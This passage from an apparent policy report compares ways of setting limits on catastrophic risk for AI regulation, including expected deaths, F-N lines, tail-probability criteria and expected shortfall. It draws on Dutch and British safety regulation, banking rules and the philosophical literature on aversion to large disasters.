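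The same thing happened with Dutch roads. The government set a separate limit for each kilometre on the risk from transporting hazardous materials. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometre routes. On one, every kilometre is exactly at the limit. On the other, one kilometre exceeds it fivefold and the rest have very little risk. The first route passes and the second fails, although the second has less total risk.

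A limit on expected deaths would not by itself solve either of these problems. A limit of one expected death per company would also give companies a reason to split, and a limit per kilometre would also favour the more dangerous route. The government has to set the total first and give each company a share of it. If the shares are measured in expected deaths, the government can then check the total by adding up the shares in use.

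They don't specify how large the government should make each share. Jongejan would ideally base the shares on what it costs each site to reduce its risk further, so that society gets the most safety for its money. Since these costs are hard to find out, he suggests using the quantity of dangerous material instead. In his hypothetical road network, a tonne of chlorine counts as much as eight tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas, because the legal threshold for chlorine is eight times lower. The busiest of six routes carries 36% of the adjusted total, so it gets 36% of the national F-N line. Jongejan admits that the method lacks scientific rigour. An AI regulator could similarly use the number of users or the amount of training compute, but either would track danger much less closely than tonnes of chlorine do.

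It is harder to decide which deaths to attribute to which developer. Suppose two developers each release a model that would be enough for an attack, and attackers using either one cause one expected death a year in total. If each developer compares its model with a world without AI, each reports one expected death, and the reports sum to two. If each compares it with a world in which the other model already exists, each reports none, and the sum is zero. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI organisations increasingly measure risk relative to a baseline, but do so inconsistently. Until developers share a baseline and a rule for dividing joint responsibility, a regulator cannot simply add up their figures, even if they all report expected deaths.

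### How HSE came to use expected deaths

According to the withdrawn guide for inspectors, HSE's specialists adopted expected deaths because research had questioned the use of "explicit mathematic scale aversion", meaning a formula that gives extra weight to deaths in large accidents. HSE's software tools calculated both expected deaths, or PLL, and a "risk integral" designed for major-accident sites, but HSE told inspectors to use PLL when they judged whether an operator had done enough.

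O'Donnell's 2009 paper describes two reports on how society views accidents that kill many people. The first, a literature review for HSE, found little evidence that society is averse to large death tolls as such. People seemed to respond more to dread, to whether a company or the government was to blame, and to what an accident suggested about future dangers. The second, by consultants, found some support for considering the size of accidents in the overall decision, but on balance advised against building it into the numerical estimate.

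Høj shows that the formula can give extreme values. He values preventing one death at 7 million Swiss francs. If the badness of an accident rises with the square of the number of deaths, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as a loss of 7 trillion francs. If it rises with the cube, the loss is 7,000 trillion, although the world's yearly output was under 100 trillion. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of a large accident, such as economic disruption, and adding them explicitly. An analyst who did this could still conclude that large accidents are disproportionately bad, but would have to explain why and by how much.

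HSE set the boundary between tolerable and "uncomfortably high" risk at a PLL of 75,000 and the boundary of broadly acceptable risk at 520. It gave no unit, but the figures fit deaths per million years. Summing the British line, 10⁻²/N, from 1 to 1,000 deaths gives 0.075 expected deaths a year, or 75,000 in a million years. Summing the lower line, 10⁻⁴/N, from 1 to 100 deaths gives 520 in a million years. HSE therefore appears to have ended the two lines at different numbers of deaths, which would explain why the PLL boundaries differ by a factor of 144 although HSE describes them as two orders of magnitude apart.

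The conversion also made the upper boundary looser for some sites. HSE seems to have calculated it for a site whose curve follows the line all the way to 1,000 deaths, like the second system in the comparison above. A site with only one possible accident, which kills 50 people once in 5,000 years, lies exactly on the limit that HSE published in 2001, but it has only 0.01 expected deaths a year, or 10,000 in a million years. The accident could happen as often as once in about 670 years before the site reached the upper boundary of 75,000. Switching from an F-N line to expected deaths therefore loosens the limit for some hazards and tightens it for others, depending on the shape of their curves.

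PLL did prove useful in planning. Expected deaths can be added up across places as well as accidents, so HSE could map them for every 100-by-100-metre square around a chemical site, and planners could see where more houses would add most to the total. O'Donnell describes a trial in which more than 0.01 expected deaths a year in one square would indicate that further building was inadvisable.

### Replies from the other side

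Some defenders of F-N lines accept the mathematics but deny that it matters much. Jongejan thinks a formal link between F-N lines and expected utility theory is unlikely, but he still considers the lines practical tools for roughly balancing risk against other interests. O'Donnell similarly describes them as comparison lines that might initially guide HSE's advice. If an official uses the line to decide which refinery needs a closer look, and may depart from it for good reasons, it hardly matters that the verdicts on two refineries are inconsistent.

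This is a reasonable defence of the way Britain and the Netherlands used their lines. It is weaker for AI, which has no close equivalent of a single site. One company may operate several models, each available across the world, and Koessler and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to cover harm anywhere. Such a limit is close to a global budget, which requires figures that can be added together.

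Another reply is that an average leaves out too much. A hazard that kills one person every year and a hazard that kills a million people once in a million years both have one expected death a year. People can learn from the yearly deaths, but the rarer hazard might give no warning. O'Donnell notes that an F-N curve is more informative than expected deaths because it also shows whether small, frequent accidents or large, rare ones contribute most to the total.

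However, that argument only supports drawing the curve. Evans and Verlander object to the criterion line, so a regulator can publish the curve and still limit expected deaths. The limit would still treat the two hazards alike. Anyone who believes the million-death hazard is worse must give large events more weight or add a second limit for them, and needs a reason for either. Expected deaths are also hardest to estimate when rare, very large events account for most of them.

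Adding up harm assumes that the badness of one accident doesn't depend on which others occur. An approach that Jongejan takes from the risk analyst Tim Bedford relies on this assumption. A decision-maker scores the number of accidents of each size separately, and when accidents are rare, the result is close to a sum in which each frequency has a fixed weight. But Jongejan doubts that people judge each accident separately from the others. Two epidemics in one year might overwhelm hospitals that could have coped with either alone. An estimate of expected deaths can include these extra deaths if the risk model includes the overload, but a regulator who adds up separate estimates from two developers will miss them.

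The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to judging risks by their averages. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) points out that it matters morally whether people take a risk, run it or impose it on others. Risking one's own life to earn a fortune, for example, is very different from risking someone else's. A probability-weighted average leaves out who chose the risk, who consented to it and who benefits. Hansson also denies that a risk is acceptable whenever total benefits exceed total risks. His example is a polluting factory that benefits the whole Swedish economy while its neighbours bear all the health risk. He thinks every person has a right not to be put at risk by others, which can normally be overridden only in that person's own interest. A developer would therefore have to justify the risk to each person, even if the total is small.

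Much of this criticism applies equally to F-N lines, which also count only deaths and frequencies. It is a stronger objection to a budget that developers can trade. If one company transfers 0.6 expected deaths of its budget to another, the total stays the same, but the risk may fall on different people, who may get no benefit from the second company's model. Hansson would also oppose applying one standard to every sector, because he thinks decisions about risk are part of larger political questions in each field, such as how to organise medicine or traffic. Koessler and colleagues count a common standard among the benefits of measuring cyber and biological risks in the same unit. A government could accept part of Hansson's criticism and still limit expected deaths, for example by refusing trades that move risk onto people who have not agreed to it.

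## What does a limit on the chance of a mass-casualty event miss?

A regulator who doubts any estimate of how bad the worst events could be can limit only how often they happen. A tail-probability criterion requires that

P(an event kills at least K people within a year) ≤ p₀

where K is the casualty level and p₀ is the highest yearly probability that the regulator tolerates. With K at 100,000 and p₀ at 10⁻⁵, a hazard passes if the chance of an event with 100,000 or more deaths is no greater than 1 in 100,000 a year. How far the death toll goes beyond K has no effect on the result.

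### The case for a single probability

The criterion can be stated in one sentence, and analysts can put it to forecasters as a yes-or-no question with a date. Similar casualty thresholds already appear in AI laws and forecasting surveys.

A limit on the chance of a mass-casualty event also requires less accuracy from the risk model than a limit on expected deaths. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) criticizes reducing disasters to yes-or-no events, but grants that such forecasts are not especially prone to model error, whereas forecasts of the size of the harm are. Suppose that outbreaks with at least 1,000 deaths follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model of a fat tail, where rare, very large events account for much of the harm. The chance that an outbreak kills more than x people is then (1,000/x)^α. The tail exponent α sets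 how quickly large outbreaks become rare, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If analysts cannot tell whether α is 1.5 or 1.25, the chance that an outbreak passes 100,000 deaths could be 0.1% or 0.3%. The expected deaths from outbreaks that large, averaged over all outbreaks with at least 1,000 deaths, could be 300 or about 1,600 per outbreak. The probability is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three and the expected deaths by a factor of about five, because a fatter tail makes large outbreaks both more likely and more deadly.

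Some people will also think the criterion measures the right thing, because they see any attack that kills at least 100,000 people as an intolerable failure of government. On that view, the task is to prevent all such attacks, whatever their size. The American aviation limit that Koessler and colleagues cite treats all failures that prevent a safe landing alike. An airliner holds a few hundred people at most, so the regulator loses little by ignoring the exact number on board. Deaths from an engineered pathogen, however, are limited only by the world's population.

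### Two hazards with the same probability

Suppose that one hazard has a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵ of killing 200,000 people and another has the same probability of killing 200 million. If the threshold K is 100,000 deaths, the limit treats the two hazards the same, although the first causes 2 expected deaths a year and the second 2,000. If a new AI model raised the death toll of the first hazard to that of the second without making an attack any more likely, the limit would not require its developer to add any safeguards.

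A hazard can even come to meet the limit while its expected deaths rise. Suppose attackers abandon a pathogen that would kill 200,000 people for one that is harder to make but would kill 200 million, and the yearly probability of a successful attack falls from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵. The hazard would now meet a limit set between those two probabilities, but expected deaths would rise from 4 a year to 2,000. Taleb describes a similar effect in options trading. When the tail gets fatter, the value of a bet that pays a fixed sum above some price almost always moves in the opposite direction to the value of an option that pays more the further the price rises.

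How much the criterion misses depends on the shape of the tail. Taleb compares the expected harm from all events above a threshold K with K multiplied by the probability of exceeding it. For a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, the ratio of the first to the second approaches 1 as K increases, so an event that passes a high threshold usually passes it only slightly. For a fat tail, the ratio approaches α/(α − 1), which is 3 when α is 1.5 and 5 when α is 1.25. Taleb concludes that there is no "typical" disaster under fat tails, and compares a yes-or-no disaster forecast to health insurance that pays the same lump sum for every serious illness. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) puts pandemics in the fat-tailed class. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues, therefore calls binary forecasts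 mathematically inadequate for events like Covid-19.

That objection is right about what a probability leaves out, but the probability is still useful because an estimate of expected deaths needs it as an input.

### Harm below the casualty level

Deaths in events that kill fewer than K people don't count toward the limit. If K is 100,000, ten attacks a year that each kill 99,000 people would meet the limit despite causing 990,000 deaths a year. A regulator can lower K, but smaller events are usually more frequent and soon account for most of the probability, which then shows little about the worst events. In the three-event hazard at the start, lowering K from 1,000 to 10 cuts the million-death event's share of the probability from about a hundredth to about a ten-thousandth.

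Whether a model meets the limit also depends on who defines an event or a scenario. Suppose a developer estimates that its model has a yearly probability of 4 × 10⁻⁵ of contributing to a biological attack that kills at least 100,000 people. If the limit of 10⁻⁵ applies to each scenario, the developer can divide the attack into five scenarios, one for each pathogen, each with a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁶ and therefore below the limit. The regulator can prevent this by limiting the total across scenarios, since the frequencies of separate scenarios add up.

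Deciding what counts as part of an event is harder. If terrorists release a pathogen in three cities and 40,000 people die in each, the attack could count as one event above K or three below it. A developer could also leave out people who die because hospitals are full, which might lower an estimate from 110,000 deaths to 90,000. That omission would reduce expected deaths by less than a fifth but remove the scenario from the tail probability. A workable rule would have to specify which attacks belong together, which deaths count and for how long after the attack.

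### The same argument in banking

Banks had long relied on a similar measure. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio has only a set, small probability of exceeding over a given period. If a bank's ten-day VaR at a 1% probability is £100 million, it has a 1% chance of losing more than that in ten days. VaR is the loss calculated for a chosen probability, whereas a tail-probability criterion limits the chance of exceeding a chosen loss. But requiring this bank's VaR to stay below £100 million is the same test as requiring the chance of a larger loss to stay below 1%.

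In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) set out four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". The first three are that a portfolio that never does better than another should not count as safer, that doubling every position should double the risk, and that adding a sum of cash should reduce the risk by that sum. VaR lacks only the fourth, subadditivity, which requires the risk of two portfolios combined to be no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

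The failure appears when a bank chooses between two ways to lend £100 million. It can make one loan with a 0.8% chance of total loss, or two independent loans of £50 million with a 0.8% chance each. The expected loss is £800,000 either way. With the single loan, the chance of any loss is below 1%, so value at risk (VaR) at the 1% level is zero. With two loans, the chance that at least one fails is about 1.6%, so VaR is £50 million. A bank that wanted to minimise VaR would therefore make the single loan, even though splitting the money cuts the chance of losing all of it from 0.8% to 0.0064%.

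The same can happen with deaths. Under a yearly limit of 10⁻⁵, a single hazard that would kill 200 million people passes if its yearly probability is 0.8 × 10⁻⁵. Two separate hazards that each have that probability and would each kill 100 million fail, because their combined probability is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Expected deaths are 1,600 a year in both cases. Somebody who wants to prevent every catastrophe might defend this result because the second case brings twice as many on average, but somebody who fears the largest catastrophes most would reject it.

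Another objection to VaR applies less well to a tail-probability limit. Heath, in a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, objected that VaR does not let a firm allocate its risk limit among its activities. VaR limits are amounts of money, and two departments may each stay within their limits but together exceed the firm's. A tail-probability limit is a frequency, which a government can divide among developers, provided that the limit counts separate events. Such a limit would miss two attacks in the same year, with different developers' models contributing to them, that are each below K but together above it.

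Regulators eventually moved away from VaR for most market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, wrote in *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) that the old VaR rules had "incentivised banks to take on tail risk". A trader could, for instance, sell insurance against a crash with a 0.5% chance of happening and collect the premiums. VaR at the 1% level would be the same whether the crash would cost the bank £100 million or £10 billion. An AI developer under a tail-probability limit would have a similar incentive to ignore how bad an event above K could get.

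The Committee replaced VaR with expected shortfall in 2016 and kept the change when it revised the standard in 2019. In banking, expected shortfall is the average loss in a fixed share of the worst cases. The Committee chose the worst 2.5%, which it expected to capture about as much risk as VaR at the 1% level. For a bell curve the two measures are almost equal, with expected shortfall at 2.34 standard deviations and VaR at 2.33. For a Pareto tail with an α of 1.5, expected shortfall is about 1.6 times VaR, so the change is strictest for the heavy-tailed portfolios that VaR treated too leniently.

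*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* shows that expected shortfall is also subadditive for any distribution of losses. According to *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002), it is the smallest coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses and never falls below VaR. Regulators who want to replace VaR with a measure that has these properties therefore cannot find a less demanding one.

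Banks still use VaR for some purposes. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in force in August 2026, requires it for the risk that borrowers default, at a level that losses should exceed in only one year in a thousand. Under the same rules, banks must rely more on stress tests and similar methods to check such a model, because they cannot robustly check it directly against past results. An AI risk limit of 10⁻⁵ a year concerns events a hundred times rarer.

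### The average beyond the casualty level

For a catastrophic hazard, the natural counterpart is the average number of deaths given that an event reaches the casualty level K. With a Pareto tail, this average follows from one property of the distribution. Among events that exceed K, the chance of exceeding some larger number x is (K/x)^α, which is the same distribution starting at K. Every such event kills at least K people, and adding up the chances of each further death gives an average excess of K/(α − 1). Expected shortfall is therefore

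K + K/(α − 1) = αK/(α − 1), if α is greater than 1.

*Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) gives the same result. With K at 100,000, the average is 150,000 deaths when α is 3, 300,000 when α is 1.5, and 1.1 million when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. An event cannot kill more people than exist, so severity can be capped, which makes the average finite but heavily dependent on the cap.

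When a bank cannot model a loss well and cannot produce a stress scenario that its supervisor accepts, the Basel rules require it to use the maximum possible loss. For a pandemic, the equivalent would be to assume that everybody dies, so a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵ would mean 80,000 expected deaths a year. Few AI models with any biological capability would meet a limit on expected deaths calculated this way, so developers would have a strong reason to produce a credible estimate of severity.

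Expected shortfall is harder to check than a probability. A good scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but no such rule exists for the banking version of expected shortfall alone, only for expected shortfall and VaR together (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015, *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*). Fixing K in advance makes the problem easier, because the average loss above a fixed threshold is an ordinary average, which forecasters can be scored on in the usual way (*What is the best risk measure in practice?*, 2013). But forecasts can be scored only if events above K have happened, and for a limit of 10⁻⁵ there will be almost none.

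### Adding casualty levels

A regulator can distinguish the two hazards with yes-or-no questions if it asks about several casualty levels. Suppose the limits are 10⁻⁵ a year for at least 100,000 deaths, 10⁻⁷ for at least 10 million and 10⁻⁹ for at least a billion. These limits form a stepped F-N line. The hazard that kills 200,000 people passes, but the one that kills 200 million exceeds the middle limit by a factor of 100.

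Adding limits at two more death tolls greatly reduces the expected deaths the criterion could allow. With only the first limit, events above 100,000 deaths could cause up to 80,000 expected deaths a year, if each event killed all eight billion people. With all three limits, the maximum is about 206. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) proposes a similar method that bank supervisors could use, testing VaR at several levels at once as an indirect check on expected shortfall.

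However, a stepped line still treats all events between two steps alike, so an attack that kills 9 million people counts the same as one that kills 100,000. More steps shrink the gaps but require more estimates of very small probabilities. A stepped line also has the inconsistency that Evans and Verlander found in F-N lines. Two hazards can each exceed their own limits and still pass when they are judged together against the sum of those limits.

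### Joining a probability to an average

The other repair keeps one casualty level and adds a limit on expected shortfall, the average number of deaths in events that reach that level. A regulator might require that events with 100,000 or more deaths have a yearly probability of at most 10⁻⁵ and kill at most a million people on average. Multiplying the two limits gives a maximum of 10 expected deaths a year from such events. The hazard that kills 200,000 people again passes, and the one that kills 200 million fails.

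But a hazard that fails a limit on the average death toll of events above a fixed casualty level can pass by becoming more dangerous. A hazard that kills 200 million people once in 100 million years and does nothing else causes only 2 expected deaths a year, but it fails because its average is 200 million. If it also produces attacks that kill exactly 100,000 people each, with a yearly frequency of 9.99 × 10⁻⁶, the total frequency just reaches 10⁻⁵ and the average falls to about 300,000, so it passes both limits.

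The banking version avoids this by averaging over a fixed share of the worst cases. In the worst 1 in 100,000 years, the original hazard kills 200,000 people on average, counting the years in which nothing happens. With the extra attacks, the average rises to about 300,000, as it should. Norton and colleagues describe the reverse calculation, called *buffered probability of exceedance*, which starts from a chosen average and gives the share of worst cases that has that average. For an average of 100,000 deaths, the share is 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the hazard that kills 200,000 people and 2 × 10⁻² for the one that kills 200 million.

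| Measure | Hazard that kills 200,000 | Hazard that kills 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of 100,000 or more deaths | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Expected deaths a year | 2 | 2,000 |
| Average deaths in an event above 100,000 | 200,000 | 200 million |
| Buffered probability for an average of 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻² |
| Three-step line | Passes | Fails |

For very rare hazards, the banking version is equivalent to a limit on expected deaths. If a hazard kills anybody in at most 1 in 100,000 years, all its deaths fall within the worst 1 in 100,000 years, and the average over those years is its expected deaths a year multiplied by 100,000. Limiting that average to a million deaths is therefore the same as limiting expected deaths to 10 a year. The regulator then has to estimate severity, which a tail-probability criterion was meant to avoid.

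## Should one large disaster count for more than many small ones?

The dispute over large-event aversion is about the shape of the disutility function, d(n), which represents how bad a regulator judges an event with n deaths to be. If the function is linear, every death adds the same disutility. If it is convex, each further death in the same event adds more than the one before, and if it is concave, each adds less. The formula d(n) = n^b can take any of these shapes, depending on b.

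| | b = 1/2 (concave) | b = 1 (linear) | b = 2 (convex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disutility of one event with 1,000 deaths | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Disutility of 1,000 events with one death each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Separate deaths as bad as one event with 1,000 deaths | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If a regulator weights an accident that kills n people by n^b, then with b = 2 it should accept up to a million separate deaths to prevent one accident that kills 1,000 people. With b = 1/2, it should prefer that accident to 33 separate deaths. Neither trade is very appealing, but the Dutch F-N line implies something close to the first. Its slope exponent is 2, and for a site with only one kind of accident, limiting frequency × n^b gives an F-N line with a slope exponent of b.

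The function also has to apply to each event, not to the yearly total. A function of the total would give the same score to 1,000 road crashes in a year that each kill one person and to a single explosion that kills 1,000.

Ale (2014), in *Better science does not make decisions easier*, gives the usual engineering argument for a convex function, which is that the probability of events with large consequences has to fall disproportionately if the utility is to stay the same. Ale cites a line of work that goes back to Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 essay on gambling. Bernoulli argued that money matters more to people who have less of it, so losing a second £10,000 hurts a household more than losing the first. This reasoning doesn't carry over to deaths, because each death happens to a different person, and the thousandth victim of an explosion loses no more than the first. Justifying a convex function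 for deaths therefore requires some other harm that grows faster than the number of victims.

### Harms that grow faster than the death toll

Hospitals provide the clearest example. An attack might leave 1,000 people needing intensive care in a region with 200 free beds. If 20% of patients die with a bed and 60% die without one, the attack kills 520 people. Had the same patients arrived one at a time, all would have had a bed and 200 would have died. Crowding therefore makes the attack 2.6 times as deadly. But a risk model that includes the overload already counts the 320 additional deaths, so squaring the 520 to account for crowding would count them twice.

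The same applies to people who die later because a disaster closed clinics, interrupted vaccination or cut off food supplies. These deaths may well rise faster than the direct ones, since a country can replace a few hundred nurses more easily than a fifth of all its nurses. If a pandemic kills 10 million people directly and the breakdown of services kills 20 million more, it should count as 30 million deaths, three times the direct toll. A function with b = 2 would instead count each direct death as heavily as 10 million separate deaths, a factor far larger than any plausible estimate of disruption would support.

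Economic losses fit Bernoulli's argument better, because a large disaster can hit the same households and public budget repeatedly. Jongejan argues in the thesis on Dutch safety policy that bearing a risk typically costs more than the expected loss when people cannot buy full insurance at a fair price. The cost-benefit studies behind the Dutch dikes ignore this extra cost. They also value deaths linearly, while the government's limit for chemical sites gives extra weight to large death tolls. Jongejan's argument is a good reason to add a premium for uninsured losses to the dike studies, but not to value each death more highly when more people drown.

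A disaster can also destroy a community. If 1,000 people die in a village of 1,200, the survivors lose most of their neighbours, their institutions and perhaps their dialect. The same number of deaths spread across a large country would not cause this loss, and a death toll does not include it. But the loss depends on the share of the community that dies, so a formula based only on the number of deaths, n, would give the same extra weight to 1,000 deaths in a city of ten million. Scattered deaths may also leave more people bereaved, because fewer of the victims are related to each other.

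Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, reject measuring an accident's societal impact by any function of deaths alone. They treat accidents as signals about future risk. A train crash that kills dozens of people may cause little alarm because people understand trains, whereas a small accident in an unfamiliar technology can suggest that experts have misjudged its risks. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths but had major consequences for the American nuclear industry.

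Such a reaction can be rational. Suppose experts think there is a 90% chance that a new type of plant fails once in a million years and a 10% chance that it fails once in a thousand years. Their average estimate is about one failure in 10,000 years. If a plant fails in its first year, they should become 99% confident in the higher rate, and their average estimate rises to about one failure in 1,000 years. Expected deaths from future failures have increased tenfold, even if this failure killed nobody. An analyst can include the value of this information, or the cost of the public's reaction, without making deaths in large accidents count for more.

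### Is extinction a special case?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because people could recover from the first and civilisation might then continue for a very long time.

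A convex function does not adequately capture the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the second war kills 80 million more than the first. If harm is the number of deaths raised to the power b, extinction is 1% worse with b = 1 and 2% worse with b = 2. Moving from b = 1 to b = 2 also multiplies the weight of a factory explosion that kills 1,000 people by a thousand.

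Parfit's judgement fits better into a function with a separate term for the future:

d(n) = n + L × r(n)

Here r(n) is the probability that humanity never recovers from an event with n deaths, and L is the number of future lives that would then never exist. If L is a trillion, extinction counts for about 126 times as much as the deaths of everyone alive today. A disaster that kills four billion people and has a 1% chance of permanently preventing recovery also causes an expected loss of ten billion future lives. Each life still has the same weight, but large events matter more because r(n) rises with the number of deaths, from practically zero for a factory explosion.

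The value of L is hard to settle. Philosophers who think an outcome can only be bad if it is bad for somebody would set it at or near zero, since people who never exist lose nothing. Those who count future lives have to guess how long humanity would otherwise last, and that guess can easily outweigh the rest of the calculation because the world's population no longer caps the harm. If the yearly probability of extinction is one in a billion, the expected loss each year is eight people now alive and, if L is a trillion, another 1,000 future lives. A regulator who includes future lives should therefore report them separately from deaths among people now alive, so that others can see how much of the result depends on them.

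Public opinion on Parfit's comparison depends strongly on how researchers describe the future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put the comparison to members of the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Fewer than a quarter of those who got the plain version agreed with Parfit about which difference was greater. About three-quarters agreed when told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future. This suggests that many people will give extinction a special status if they think about the future, but do not think about it unprompted.

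Extinction also differs from other disasters in that nobody survives to correct the mistake. Officials who underestimate the risk of a chemical plant can tighten the rules after an explosion. That is a reason to leave a larger margin for error where a mistake would be final, regardless of how much weight each death is given.

### Equal lives and equal risks

The simplest argument against a convex function is that it leads to more deaths. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first eliminates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, which prevents one expected death a year. The second prevents 100 separate deaths a year. With b = 2, the first programme scores 1,000 and the second only 100, so the government would choose the first and let 99 more people die in an average year, because the function gives less weight to deaths that happen separately.

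In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) showed that a preference for sharing risks equally, other things being equal, conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. This is a less obvious objection to counting one large disaster for more than many small ones.

If one of two workers has a 20% chance of dying and the other has none, expected deaths are 0.2. If their employer instead divides the danger so that each has an independent 10% chance, expected deaths are still 0.2, but the chance that both die rises from zero to 1%, the chance that exactly one dies falls from 20% to 18%, and the chance that neither dies rises from 80% to 81%.

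Anyone who prefers the equal arrangement because of its death toll must therefore think that a 1% chance of two deaths is less bad than a 2% chance of one. That means d(2) < 2d(1), so the second death adds less than the first. The same comparison works if other people are certain to die, so each further death must add less than the one before. The disutility function must then be concave, which corresponds to what Keeney calls a "risk prone" utility function. A regulator with b = 2 would score the unequal arrangement at 0.20 and the equal one at 0.22, and so would leave one worker with all the risk.

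Keeney's result shows a conflict between fairness and aversion to large accidents when both are expressed in a utility function of the number of deaths. Such a function contains no information about who was at risk. A regulator can judge fairness separately, for example by capping each person's risk, and still be averse to large accidents. The two aims may then favor different choices without being contradictory.

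The result also assumes that the individual risks are independent. Treich, Bernard and Rheinberger (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, argue that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes, and they work out when more equality and more correlation together make a situation more catastrophic. In the two-worker case, expected disutility is

s × d(1) + q × (d(2) − 2d(1))

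where s is the sum of the two individual risks and q is the probability that both workers die. Fairness matters to this total only through q. If the workers toss a coin to decide who takes the 20% risk, each has a 10% chance of dying but they never both die, so the risk is equal and q is zero. If they share a vehicle that has a 10% chance of a fatal crash, each again has a 10% chance, but q is 10%. With b = 2, the coin toss scores 0.2 and the shared vehicle 0.4.

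Pandemics resemble the shared vehicle. Suppose each of eight billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from some hazard in a year. The hazard might kill about eight unconnected people every year, or it might have a one-in-a-billion chance each year of killing everyone. Individual risks are equal either way, so a preference for sharing risk equally gives no reason to choose one over the other. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes this fairness of process from fairness of outcome. Equality of outcome would favour extinction, since everyone would share the same fate, which is a good reason not to make it the only goal. Keeney's objection to large-event aversion is therefore much weaker for pandemics than for industrial accidents, where planners can choose whether to concentrate a danger on a few people.

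### What do people prefer?

Regulators have often defended steep F-N lines by arguing that the public is averse to large accidents. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, tested Keeney's conflict between equalizing risks and avoiding catastrophe. They compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N with an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. In a population of 100, the second option has a 37% chance of no deaths, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. A majority showed aversion to catastrophe rather than a preference for equal risks.

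People sometimes risk a larger disaster to avoid certain deaths. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between 400 certain deaths and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths and a one-third chance of none. Expected deaths were equal, and 78% chose the gamble. When another group read the same options described as 200 people saved for certain or a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. Because the preference reversed with the wording, it is a poor basis for choosing an exponent to weight large disasters.

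In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) studied this question for the London Underground, where one accident can kill many more people than a typical car crash. They separated the effect of an accident's size from that of its setting and found no significant premium for preventing deaths in large accidents. However, respondents' answers supported valuing the prevention of an Underground death about 50% more highly than that of a road death, because of features such as passengers' lack of control. People who seem averse to large accidents may therefore be reacting to the kinds of activity that produce them.

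Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies from the decision sciences, psychology and behavioural economics. They defined catastrophe aversion as preferring a narrower spread of possible losses when the average is the same, and found more evidence against it than for it. Their finding undermines the claim that steep F-N lines reflect what the public wants, though officials might have other good reasons for drawing them.

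A Dutch survey helps explain why such preferences are hard to measure. In *The Cost of Risk Aversion*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Prevaes (2023) asked 43 people to choose between certain and uncertain sums of money. Some of the choices were described as flood insurance. Prevaes also asked how much extra income they would want before moving to the unprotected side of a dike, where they would be more likely to drown. Some participants were recruited through a flood-risk consultancy and 25 worked in the field, so the sample did not represent the general public.

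In the flood questions, the disutility of a financial loss rose with roughly the 0.72 power of its size, so a loss ten times as large felt only about five times as bad. But respondents gave small probabilities too much weight and treated probabilities below 1 in 100 as largely the same. When Prevaes applied their preferences to Dutch flood standards, the permitted flood probabilities generally fell by about a factor of ten, at an extra cost of €37 a year for each resident. The weighting of probabilities influenced this result most.

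The survey did not test large-event aversion, because respondents did not compare many deaths in one flood with the same number in separate accidents. The thesis assumes that 20 deaths together are worse than 20 apart. Its finding about probabilities is still a reason for caution in asking the public where to draw an F-N line. The British and Dutch limits at 1,000 deaths are both far below 1 in 1,000 a year. If people cannot tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, their answers will reveal little about which line they prefer.

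### Avoiding catastrophes before counting deaths

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher gave catastrophes priority without a weighting formula. Schaerlaekens (2025), in *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use safety planning?*, applies the rules from Rescher's 1983 book *Risk* to decisions about where to build hazardous plants. Under these rules, planners should, in order of precedence, dismiss extremely remote possibilities, avoid catastrophes, and minimise the expected loss of life.

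Suppose planners must choose between two sites for a factory. The first has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 2,000 people, or 0.02 expected deaths a year. At the second, no accident could kill more than five people, but the expected deaths are 0.5 a year. If the planners regard the large accident as realistic, they must choose the second site, although it has 25 times as many expected deaths. If they consider a 1 in 100,000 chance too remote to matter, they must choose the first, because they then count no deaths there.

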